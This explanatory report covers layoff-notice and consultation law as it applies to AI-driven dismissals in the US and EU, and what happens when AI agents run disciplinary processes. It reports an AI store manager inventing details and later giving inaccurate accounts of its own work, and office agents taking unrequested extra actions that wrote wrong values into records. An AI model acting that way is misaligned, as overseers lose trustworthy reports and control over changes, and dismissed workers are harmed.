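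*SB 951* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains why the committee folded the bill into Cal-WARN. The bill had already come down to 60 days and 50 workers, but it still covered contractors and had its own list of recipients. The committee worried that a single layoff could bring two sets of duties for different people. It also changed the causation test in the workers' favour. The June draft applied only to layoffs "caused in whole" by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected that nobody could establish this, because companies cut jobs for several reasons at once. The committee agreed and widened the test to include layoffs in which AI was a substantial part of the cause.

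Employers won most of the other arguments. They said that naming a product and its supplier would expose business strategy to competitors, and the signed law requires employers to name only the type of system. They also pointed out that a ban on dismissals during the notice period made no exception for misconduct. The June draft included an exception, which would have solved that problem, but the final law dropped the ban altogether.

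It isn't clear what an employer risks by leaving out the new details. According to the law firm Littler's note *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), SB 951 doesn't change Cal-WARN's penalties. The civil penalty of up to $500 a day is for failing to give notice to the authorities. A company that sends its notice on time but blames "restructuring" could argue that it gave notice and at worst filled in the form badly.

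The starting date is also uncertain. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027, but the final text sets no date. California laws without one normally take effect on the following 1 January, so January 2027 seems more likely.

### New York's unticked box

New York tried disclosure first. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers on its layoff form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and those that tick the box must identify the technology. By February 2026, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none had ticked the box, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* In December, Giella still reported no notices with the box ticked.

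The employers may be telling the truth. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a survey of firms in the region. AI use had risen notably, but very few firms reported laying anyone off because of it. They were more likely to retrain workers, and some hired fewer people. Companies have less reason to hide the cause of a layoff in a central bank's survey than in a public notice.

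The form may be another reason. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the box mandatory. But National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the legislature never amended the statute to match, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer. They also have no definition of automation and no guidance on whether it must be the only cause. An employer with doubts can leave the box empty and is unlikely to face any follow-up.

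Employers talk about AI much more freely elsewhere. In the first eleven months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts for which employers cited AI, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded. These statements have their own bias. In a Resume.org survey of hiring managers that the Assembly committee cites, 59% said they stress AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". A company may tell investors that it is modernising and the labour department that it is reorganising, and no official compares the two accounts.

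The March draft of SB 951 would have let anyone report an employer to the Labor Commissioner for failing to give notice, using executives' public statements, securities filings or shareholder reports as evidence. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, publicly linked a cut of about 40% of its staff to AI tools. A statement like that would have been hard to reconcile with a notice listing the economy as the cause. Business groups feared that every speculative news story would lead to a complaint. The signed law has no such procedure, so in California, too, the employer classifies the cause of its own layoff.

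Better information would still be useful. If a hundred notices from insurers listed claims handlers, colleges could stop training people for that job. But even an honest notice would not change the layoff. Disclosure could constrain employers indirectly if it embarrassed them or triggered a further duty, though that would give them even more reason to state the cause as "restructuring".

Some proposals would require more of employers than disclosure. A New York bill, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would give workers who lose jobs to automation 90 days of continued work, equivalent wages or retraining, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. Another bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).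 It would require larger companies to report every year on the effects of AI, including jobs they chose not to refill. Those reports would at least cover the less visible changes that the Federal Reserve's survey found. Connecticut's new AI law, in force since October, also links layoff notices to AI.

### Consultation in the European Union

The European Union's Directive 98/59, on collective redundancies, covers dismissals "for one or more reasons not related to the individual workers concerned". Each member state chooses between two ways of counting them. Under the first, the period is 30 days, and the threshold depends on the size of the workplace:

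- 10 dismissals, if it normally employs more than 20 and fewer than 100 people
- 10% of the workforce, if it employs from 100 to 299
- 30 dismissals, if it employs 300 or more

Under the second, the threshold is 20 dismissals within 90 days, whatever the size of the workplace. National laws may be stricter than either.

An employer that contemplates collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives in good time "with a view to reaching an agreement", though it doesn't have to reach one. They must discuss whether the employer can avoid some of the dismissals and how it can help the workers it dismisses, for instance by retraining them. The employer must also give the representatives written information, including its reasons, the number of workers, the timetable and the criteria it proposes for choosing whom to dismiss.

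This last item covers the software, because a score that decides who goes is a selection criterion. If Xsolla had been in an EU country, its programmers' representatives could have pointed out, before anyone received a letter, that the activity score ignored their coding tools. It is debatable whether the words "activity score" alone would satisfy the directive. An employer could say that it had named its criterion, but representatives can't discuss how to reduce the harm from a score if they don't know what goes into it.

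The employer must also notify a public authority, usually the employment agency, and the dismissals can't take effect until at least 30 days later. The agency uses this period to look for ways to help the workers. Under the European Union's text, the representatives also get a copy of the notification and can send the agency their own comments.

In *Junk* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a redundancy happens when the employer gives notice, not when the job ends. German practice had treated the end of the job as the redundancy, which let employers send dismissal letters first and consult while the notice periods ran. Under the ruling, employers can send the letters only after consultation has ended and they have notified the authority. A system that emails a dismissal as soon as a score falls below a threshold would break this rule whenever the dismissal was part of a collective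 redundancy.

*Akavan* (2009) concerned the closure of the Fujitsu Siemens group's computer factory in Finland. The unions argued that the parent company had decided on the closure before consultation began. The court held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic decision compels the employer to contemplate or plan redundancies. The employer needn't have all the information ready by then, because it can supply the rest during the talks.

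In a 2024 ruling on a hotel company in Majorca, the court added that the duty to consult begins when a planned reduction *might* exceed the threshold, even if the employer hopes voluntary departures will keep the number down. In *When to start consultations on a prospective and potential collective lay-off*, De Koster asks whether the court has set the bar too high and expects the ruling to have a powerful effect on business.

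Software makes it harder to tell when an employer is "contemplating" collective redundancies. Suppose a company adopts a rule that dismisses anyone whose work a system can do more cheaply. The dismissals follow week by week, and no one ever decides to cut 100 jobs. The company could say that it never planned a collective redundancy and only noticed one when the total reached 30. But it could have tested the rule on its current staff beforehand and seen how many people would be dismissed. If courts accept that a rule with a predictable result is a plan, the company would have to consult before switching the software on.

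*Marclean* (2020) settled which period to use when counting dismissals. A dismissed Spanish worker argued that she was part of a hidden collective dismissal, because many colleagues had left in the weeks after her. The court held that the period can be any 30 or 90 consecutive days that include the worker's own dismissal, whether the other dismissals came before it, after it or both. This helps workers when cuts are gradual, because the first person dismissed can't know how many others will follow but can rely on their dismissals later.

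### A parent company's silence and a vendor's

Large groups often decide on layoffs at headquarters and leave a subsidiary to carry them out. Under Article 2(4) of the European Union's directive, an employer has the same duties whether it or a company that controls it made the decision. The employer can't defend itself by saying that the controlling company withheld the necessary information.

A software vendor can leave an employer in a similar position. Suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks staff for redundancy, and the vendor refuses to explain the ranking because the method is a trade secret. The representatives ask for the selection criteria, and the retailer says it doesn't know them.

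Article 2(4) itself doesn't cover the vendor. In *Bichat* (2018), the CJEU limited "controlling" companies to those with shares in the employer or some other legal link that gives them decisive influence over its decision-making bodies. The court wanted a test that national courts could apply with certainty. A software licence gives the vendor no say on the retailer's board, even if the retailer's managers follow the software's ranking exactly.

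But the retailer may not gain much from that. The drafters needed Article 2(4) because a subsidiary could truthfully say that someone else had made the decision. The retailer can't say this, since nobody above it ordered the layoff, and the ordinary duty to supply the criteria already falls on it. It could also have insisted on an explanation in the contract or bought a different product, whereas a subsidiary can't replace a parent that withholds information. Since Article 2(4) rejects the subsidiary's stronger excuse, it would be odd to accept the retailer's.

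The retailer's best reply is that the directive requires "relevant information" and that it has passed on everything it holds. The court hasn't ruled on this. If a national court accepted this argument, employers would have a reason to buy the least transparent software.

### Void dismissals and days of pay

The directive lets member states set most of the penalties, which differ widely. Germany's are among the harshest, as two CJEU rulings from 30 October 2025 illustrate. In *Case C-134/24, Tomann* (2025), an insolvent employer had dismissed workers without notifying the employment agency. In *Case C-402/24, Sewel* (2025), the administrator of an insolvent airline had sent a faulty notification. Some German judges wanted to soften the national rule that such dismissals are invalid, and asked whether an employer could correct a missing or faulty notification afterwards.

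An employer that sent no notification before the dismissal letters can't fix the omission by sending one afterwards. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, advises that the employer must start the whole process again. Buse's *No relief for collective redundancies* explains that the standstill guarantees the agency a minimum period to look for solutions, and a notification sent after the dismissal letters would defeat that purpose.

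Lawyers disagree about the effect of faulty notifications. JD Supra's *German Employment Law* notes that the agency's confirmation doesn't cure the fault, so an employer can't rely on it. L&E Global thinks the court left open what should happen to the dismissals. Buse reports that the court refused to accept a mere delay as a sufficient sanction. FGvW, another law firm, says any change to the German penalties is now up to the legislature.

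Germany's Works Constitution Act also requires employers to consult the works council, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace, before every dismissal. The employer must give its reasons and hear the council's view, and a dismissal without this hearing is void. The council normally has a week to respond and can't veto the decision. German courts treat a hearing as defective if the employer knowingly misleads the council about its reasons, so an employer that relied on a software score risks having the dismissal ruled void if it hides the score. Employees in a workplace without a council don't get this protection.

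Britain kept its consultation rules after leaving the EU. An employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must consult first. If it doesn't, the dismissals remain valid, but a tribunal can make a protective award, which can come to several months' pay for each worker. The tribunal bases the amount on how badly the employer failed to consult, not on what the worker lost, so somebody who found a new job the next day can still receive it.

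The German penalty does more to change an employer's behaviour, because an employer can budget for an award but can't easily run a business when 100 dismissed workers may still legally be its employees. The penalty can also be disproportionate, since a small error in a form may undo a layoff even if the employer properly consulted everyone concerned. In an insolvency, the extra wages reduce what other creditors receive, and those creditors may include former employees.

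### Eleven jobs a week at a site of 400

Take a back office with 400 full-time employees, none of them new. The company's software finds tasks it can automate and ends 11 jobs a week, two or three on each working day. That comes to about 47 jobs in 30 days and 141 in 90.

| Rule | Period | Threshold at this site | Jobs lost | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-WARN | 30 days | 50 | About 47 | No |
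| Federal WARN, ordinary count | 30 days | 132 | About 47 | No |
| Federal WARN, aggregated | 90 days | 132 | About 141 | Yes, unless the employer proves separate causes |
| EU directive, first option | 30 days | 30 | About 47 | Yes |
| EU directive, second option | 90 days | 20 | About 141 | Yes |

In California, the company would never owe its staff a Cal-WARN notice, even though it removes more than a third of them in a quarter. It would also never have to disclose the details about AI that SB 951 requires, because they are required only in a notice that the employer already has to send. Before the bill passed, Burns (2026) warned in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* that gradual restructuring and unfilled vacancies may not trigger Cal-WARN. The March draft, which set a threshold of 25 jobs in 12 months, would have applied in the third week.

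Whether Cal-WARN applies can depend on which days of the week the dismissals fall. If the company dismissed each week's 11 people on Friday, a 30-day period that began on a Friday would contain five Fridays and 55 dismissals, and Cal-WARN would apply. Spreading the same cuts through the week avoids that. A manager might find daily dismissals too unpleasant to organise, but software, or an AI agent with access to the payroll, could keep to such a schedule indefinitely.

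The federal aggregation rule does better, because the company would have to show that its weekly cuts had separate and distinct causes, and cuts made by one program for one purpose seem to have a single cause. If it gave nobody notice and the employees earned $1,000 a week, 60 days' back pay for 141 people would come to about $1.2 million, plus benefits. But the company could avoid the act by cutting ten jobs a week and finishing slightly later, since the total in any 90 days would then be at most 130, two short of the threshold.

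Under the directive, the total passes 30 in the third week, or 20 in the second week in countries that count over 90 days. Under *Marclean*, the people who left in the first week also count. If the company expected the pace to continue, it should have consulted before dismissing anyone. An employer that cut six jobs a week could stay below 30 in any 30 days and still remove about 77 people in a quarter. Those cuts would reach the 90-day threshold of 20 in the fourth week, so that threshold is much harder to evade by spreading out dismissals.

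### From layoff to poor performance

Now suppose the software still ends 11 jobs a week, but each letter cites the employee's low productivity score instead of automation. On paper, these dismissals no longer count toward any of the thresholds. The federal act doesn't count a discharge for cause. Cal-WARN defines a layoff as a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work". The directive excludes dismissals for reasons that relate to the individual worker.

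Some dismissals for poor performance really are about performance. Amazon's Baltimore warehouse dismissed an average of about 70 people every 90 days for low productivity. If Amazon replaced them to keep the same number of packers, it wasn't cutting jobs, and a layoff notice would have made little sense. The workers objected to how the system judged them, and consultation over job cuts isn't designed to fix that.

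Courts can find that a mass layoff took place even when the dismissal letters cite individual performance. In March 2025, James Bredar, a federal judge in Maryland, considered the dismissal of thousands of probationary US government employees, many of whom had received near-identical letters citing their performance. He found that agencies couldn't have assessed so many individuals in a few days, and that the government had carried out a mass layoff without the 60 days' notice required by a separate law on federal staff. An appeals court later threw out the order because the states that had sued lacked standing, so it didn't decide whether Bredar was right about the dismissals. His reasoning could apply to private employers too, but it is weaker when software chooses the cuts, because a program can assess 10,000 people overnight and produce a different score for each letter.

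A better question is whether the employer ended jobs because of low scores or used the scores only to choose whose jobs to end. If it had already decided to cut 11 people a week, the scores only determined who went. The software's design can show which happened. A rule that dismisses anyone below a fixed standard might remove 20 people one week and nobody the next, while a rule that dismisses the lowest-scoring 11 removes 11 every week, even if everybody's work improves. Later hiring is also good evidence, since an employer that dismisses 141 people for poor work and fills none of the posts probably didn't need them.

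For years, European judges have looked at why a worker left, rather than what the departure was called, when deciding who counts toward a mass layoff. In *Pujante Rivera* (2015), the CJEU counted a worker who resigned after her employer cut her pay by a quarter, because the employer had caused her departure for reasons unrelated to her. *Orefice Generators* (C-907/24, 2026) extends this approach to workers dismissed after refusing a transfer to a distant site. Otherwise, an employer could have called those workers disobedient and left them out of the count. FGvW adds that agreed terminations and early retirement can count too.

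None of these rulings involved a performance score, and a low score appears to relate to the individual. In a claim about consultation, however, British law presumes that a dismissal was a redundancy unless the employer proves otherwise. The employer would have to show poor work in each case, and a score that nobody had checked would be weak evidence.

Relabelling a layoff as individual dismissals also burdens the company more in some places than in others. In most EU countries, it would avoid one consultation but take on up to 141 separate disputes in which it might have to justify the dismissal, often by showing that it had warned the employee and given them time to improve. In Germany, it would still have to give the works council its reasons for each dismissal, because that duty covers individual dismissals as well as layoffs. In Texas, it would need no reason, so relabelling would add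 almost no burden. In California, a dismissal that rests mainly on a score will fall under SB 947's corroboration rules from July 2027.

Someone has to see the pattern before anyone can challenge the label. Each employee has only a letter about their own score, and may be too embarrassed to compare it with a colleague's. A works council that receives 11 almost identical files every week will quickly notice the pattern. In an American office without a union, the employer may have the only complete list of who left, when and why, and employees would usually have to sue to see it.

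## What changes when an AI agent runs the whole process?

A warehouse could give an AI agent access to its scanner logs, personnel files, messages and login system. The agent finds that a packer's scan rate has fallen for three weeks and opens a case. It collects the logs, asks the supervisor for comments by message, writes a four-page report and asks a manager to approve a dismissal. When the manager clicks "approve", the agent disables the packer's badge, works out the final pay and sends the dismissal letter. If the packer appeals, the agent also drafts the reply.

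Older software could do most of these jobs separately. An agent links them, so a mistake at the start is likely to reappear at every later check. If the packer's scanner was broken and the agent never looked at the repair records, the report omits the fault, the manager doesn't learn of it, and the reply to the appeal cites the same scan rates.

### What vendors sell

Several companies sell agents for the last steps of a termination. Every's *Termination Agent* (2026), launched in May, handles final pay, equity, access revocation and paperwork. StackOne's *AI Agent for Employee Offboarding* advertises connections that let a customer's own agent disable logins, transfer documents and update the personnel record once it "detects termination events". Earlier in the process, HR Acuity's assistant drafts goals for performance improvement plans, which give an employee a set period to improve, and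 summarises the meetings held during them. The company says people stay in control.

Oracle describes HR agents that "interpret signals and execute multistep work". Dicki (2026), in *Oracle Launches 8 AI Agent Apps to Automate HR Decision-Making*, reports that Oracle's April applications can make and carry out decisions on matters such as scheduling, within set limits. These descriptions don't mention choosing whom to dismiss, and because they are sales material, they don't show how many employers use the products or how well they work.

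An employer could still link the steps of the process, which might reduce the human decision between them to one database entry. If an agent cuts off access whenever a personnel record shows a termination, anyone or anything that can edit the record can fire somebody. Diallo lost three weeks' pay in Los Angeles because nobody had renewed an entry.

### The firing at Andon Market

There is no publicly documented case of an agent dismissing someone entirely on its own. The closest case happened in San Francisco in August 2026. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, had opened a shop in April and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, hired the staff, but Andon Labs formally employed them, with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026).

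One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook that required a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search for it and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".

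Even then, Luna first proposed only a verbal warning, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. A researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal talks and a written warning. Luna then recommended dismissal, or alternatively a final warning with a two-week improvement plan. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

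So people started the case, pushed for a harsher result and ended the job. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" also suggests that they aren't. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls this the first known case of an AI manager firing staff, but notes that people were involved in the final decision. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that Andon Labs overrides its agent only if a decision is illegal or unethical. That is a weak check in an at-will state, where a dismissal based on an honest mistake is usually legal.

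Luna's main fault as a manager was doing too little. *The first human fired by AI* (Pirate Wires, 2026) quotes a co-worker who called his boss "a damn near non-entity". TechFeed reports that Luna and a second agent, which ran a café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. This leniency can also hurt workers. Someone who comes in late for months and hears little about it may reasonably think that lateness is acceptable, then lose the job the same week somebody tells the agent to look up the rule.

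Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The more capable models generally chose dismissal more consistently. In a later test, the older GPT-4o chose it in only 20% of runs. Three runs per model is very few, since a model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time. But if the differences are real, an employer that switches models could change its disciplinary standard without changing its handbook.

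The replays measured how readily the models dismissed someone who really had been late. They didn't test whether an agent would clear an innocent person.

### When the agent writes the file

The manager in the warehouse receives a report with a timeline, scan rates and a comment from the supervisor. One system selected all of it, although it looks like a score plus evidence that corroborates it. SB 947 lists witness interviews among the things a reviewer may use. If the agent chose the questions, sent them to the supervisor and summarised the answers, the employer could say that its reviewer had consulted an interview, even though no person had interviewed the supervisor.

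The file may also contain things that never happened. Moneywise reports that Luna told NBC in a phone interview why the shop stocked a particular brand of tea, although the shop doesn't sell tea. Luna admitted in an apology email to "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". If an agent invented a warning in a worker's dismissal file, that warning could decide the case.

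A careful reviewer can catch an invented warning by asking to see the original. An omitted repair record is harder to catch because nothing in the report points to it. The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a well-written report may even make the reviewer less likely to look for the record.

### How often people let agents act without asking

The best data on approval habits come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that repeated approvals lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

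In a February 2026 study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measured how often users let an AI agent run with no manual approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the share at over 40% among people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions, and also reports that users approve 93% of permission requests.

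Most of the requests may have been harmless, so these numbers don't prove that the users were careless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners, about 9% compared with 5%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. They seem to stop checking each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong.

Waiting for signs of trouble is sensible when writing software, since a programmer usually notices broken code and can restore the old version, but it is a poor way to supervise dismissals. A manager who does this will hear about a wrongful lockout, if at all, only after it has harmed the packer.

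The number of requests also matters. If an agent asks for permission 12 times per case and a manager handles 30 disciplinary cases a day, the manager gets 360 requests, which take an hour at ten seconds each. Perhaps 30 of them are requests to punish someone, and the rest are for things like opening a log. If the agent asked only about the 30, the manager could spend two minutes on each in the same hour. Two minutes is still too short for a dismissal, but the important requests would no longer be mixed in with routine ones.

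### Losing a job without a dismissal

An agent that also sets the rota can end a job without proposing to dismiss anyone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post about the shop, Luna lists changes to employees' schedules among the week's decisions that no person approved in advance. An AI system's account of its own work is weak evidence, especially when the system is Luna, but according to the post, its tools did include scheduling. Luna could also watch the staff through security cameras. After seeing an employee on a phone during a quiet period, it updated the employee handbook, according to Moneywise.

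Suppose an AI agent sets a shop's rotas and has instructions to raise sales per staff hour. Each week it cuts two hours from the schedule of an assistant who started on 32 hours a week. After eight weeks the assistant is working 16 hours for half the original pay, and leaves for another job. A manager who looked at any one of the eight rotas would have seen an ordinary change.

SB 947 probably wouldn't help, because it covers disciplinary and termination decisions and the employer would call the cuts scheduling decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers decisions "of equivalent detriment" to a suspension, but only for platform workers, and a court would have to add up the cuts to find that detriment. Many legal systems treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer's conduct forced it. But a worker can point to one large pay cut more easily than to eight small ones, and may not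 know that the same agent made them all.

The employer could instead track the total effect of the agent's decisions. For example, it could require a person to review the case once the agent has cut somebody's hours by a quarter within eight weeks, which for the assistant would be after the fourth cut. Some reviews would be unnecessary, such as when a student has asked for fewer shifts before exams. The employer could also add up job losses across the site and stop the agent before it passed a threshold for layoff notice or consultation.

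### Does the law cover a system that acts?

SB 947 applies to software that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" to assist or replace human judgement. A proposal to dismiss someone is a recommendation even at the end of a four-page report, so an employer would have a weak argument that an agent which writes such a report and disables a badge doesn't produce simplified output. The statute's definition of output, as GovBuddy reproduces it, also includes "decisions" and "conclusions". If the agent dismissed the packer with no person involved, the employer would have relied solely on the system, which the law forbids.

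The law is less clear about an agent that only collects evidence. A report that lists nine slow shifts but omits that the scanner was broken pushes the manager towards dismissal without recommending it. The employer could argue that the manager decided after reading a file, as managers always have. The Labor Commissioner could reply that labelling nine shifts "slow" is a classification. The EU directive avoids most of this dispute because it covers systems that "support" a decision, which surely include an agent that writes the file.

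### Who answers for a vendor's agent?

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf. An AI agent is neither, but the company that supplies it might be the employer's legal agent. American courts are considering that question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and was unsuccessful every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, arguing that it was their agent under federal discrimination law (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). In July 2024 the court rejected his claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but let the agent claim proceed (Seyfarth, *Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). The court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates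 and advancing others (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to represent other applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join the age claim. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes a wider request for class certification as still pending. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over a practice merely because it disadvantages older people more. The law firm Duane Morris says the most recent ruling, from June 2026, dealt with Workday's motion to dismiss and isn't a final ruling on the merits. So the court has accepted the agent theory as a basis for suing, but hasn't found Workday liable.

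The theory would fit many automated firings at least as well, because an employer that lets a vendor's system choose whom to dismiss and then lock them out has delegated more than an employer that lets it sort applications. The theory fits less well when several companies are involved. An employer might rent a model from one firm, buy the connections to its payroll from another and write the instructions itself. The firm that supplies the connections could fairly say that it only passed on an order.

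Mobley's claims also concern discrimination. A packer dismissed because of a broken scanner would have to rely on another law, and in most of the United States there may not be one. SB 947 might make it possible to hold the vendor responsible, because its definition of an employer includes anyone who controls a person's hours or working conditions "directly or indirectly". A vendor whose agent sets the rota arguably does so, though it would reply that the customer chose the settings. The employer would normally remain responsible for its own part either way.

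### Controls on what the agent can do

A company can build some of the protection into the agent's permissions, which the agent can't talk its way around if the company sets them up properly. The warehouse might divide the work like this:

| Act | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Read scan logs, rotas and repair records | Agent |
| Ask the packer what happened | Agent, or a person if the packer prefers |
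| Lock the packer's login | Agent, for 24 hours; access then returns unless a person extends the lock |
| Stop the packer's pay | A person |
| Record a dismissal | A person, from an account the agent can't use |
| Decide an appeal | A person who didn't approve the dismissal |

An agent that lacks permission to dismiss workers can't end someone's employment through a misunderstanding or an extra step nobody asked for. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* suggests that such steps are a real risk. Toloka, which evaluates AI systems, ran models through 711 office tasks and graded them only on whether the database ended up exactly right. Each GPT-5.6 version scored below GPT-5.5 at comparable effort settings. In workflows that the older model reliably completed and a newer one reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were extra actions or wrong values written into a record, and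 the newer models almost never failed to find the information.

This supports limits on what an agent may change, although Toloka didn't test such limits and later models may behave differently. The main drawback is the time they take, both for the people who must now enter each dismissal and for the staff who maintain the permissions. The limits also have to cover indirect routes, because an agent that can't record a dismissal might still end someone's employment by changing the end date of their contract.

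If dismissals must be carried out from a separate account, a manager has to leave the agent's approval screen, log in elsewhere, and enter the worker's name and the reason. This stops the agent from acting through a manager's open session and makes dismissal a more deliberate act than clicking a button. The extra step takes a few minutes per dismissal, and in a very small firm the same person may hold every account. The idea comes from accounting, where one employee requests a payment and another releases it. That analogy is the only evidence that a separate account would prevent wrongful firings, and a manager can copy a wrong name into the second system as easily as approve it in the first.

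A suspension that expires by itself limits how long a mistake can last. If nobody reviews the packer's case within a day, the badge starts working again. The employer should keep paying the packer in the meantime, or the packer still loses wages because of the delay. If 100 workers are each suspended for two paid days and 95 are then justifiably dismissed, the employer pays 190 days' wages to people it then fires. A slow review could also let a thief back in, so in serious cases the employer may want to require a decision before the suspension expires. The evidence for this control comes from individual disasters, such as Manjang's 139 days without an account, not from trials.

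Using evidence from outside the agent has better support, because people in that same hiring experiment were more accurate when they had information the AI lacked. For the packer, the reviewer could call the supervisor, look up the scanner's repair history and hear from the packer without relying on the agent's summary. This prevents one omission from passing through every stage, and it takes the reviewer perhaps half an hour. An agent's own records can be very incomplete. At Andon Market, Luna had formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. The gap happened to favour the employee, but a system that fails to log lateness could equally fail to log that it had approved a later start.

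Finally, a tribunal needs logs recorded automatically as the agent works. They should show which files the agent opened, what instructions people gave it, which model it used, and what the reviewer saw before approving. Such a log would reveal a leading question like the one about the "right fit", and would make it harder for an employer to invent an explanation afterwards. It would also contain other employees' private messages, so the employer would have to restrict who can read it and for how long. The Amsterdam appeal against Uber is good evidence that such records can decide a case, but not that keeping them prevents mistakes.

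An agent's own explanation is no substitute for logs that separate human decisions from AI ones. When a reader on the forum Hacker News asked for such logs, Luna replied in a blog post with a description of its working week. Luna also wrote "I don't know why I said that" in its email about the tea.

### Could an agent give workers a fairer hearing?

There is a good case that an agent could improve these reviews. It can read three months of scan logs for every flagged packer, which a hurried clerk won't do. It can also compare the packer with colleagues on the same shift, check whether the scanner went in for repair, and take the packer's account in Polish at midnight. In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, reviewing all 990 removals took 495 hours at thirty minutes each. If an agent assembled the evidence well enough to cut each review to ten minutes, the total would fall to 165 hours, and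 many more companies might agree to review every removal.

Some people also object to AI managers less in practice than in theory. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which online workers had either a human or an AI manager. The two groups didn't differ significantly in performance, motivation or how fairly they felt they were treated, but in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. However, the workers didn't depend on these tasks for their livelihood as they would on a job. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI "clones" that stand in for managers, workers wanted a protected right to ask for human-only interactions. Someone accused of theft would have an especially good reason to want that right.

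Luna's record also gives optimists some support. It issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, and it suggested an alternative to dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, The Next Web reports. But he also warned, according to The Star, that companies increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals".

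How an agent treats a worker also depends on what information people give it. When Andon Labs replayed the search for a replacement 21 times across different models, the models always recommended hiring a candidate with several warning signs. After the lab reminded them how the previous employee had behaved, they proposed checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs, TechFeed reports. An employer that wants evidence that could clear a worker should therefore ask for it explicitly, perhaps by running a second agent whose only task is to argue against the dismissal. It could test that agent on old cases that turned out to be mistakes, with the decisive record stored somewhere the agent isn't told to check. But if both agents use the same model and records, they may well miss the same things.

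Workers can use AI as well. An assistant on the courier's phone could sort the order history and show that every location mismatch happened at one restaurant. So far, many people seem to use these tools mainly to write complaints, with mixed results. Kingsley Napley (2026), a British law firm, warns that AI-written grievances can contain false claims and legal language the employee doesn't understand, so the employee may be unable to back up the allegations in a meeting. A half-page list of dates, each linked to an order, would be more useful to the courier than a ten-page legal letter, because the courier could explain every line and a reviewer could check it in a few minutes.
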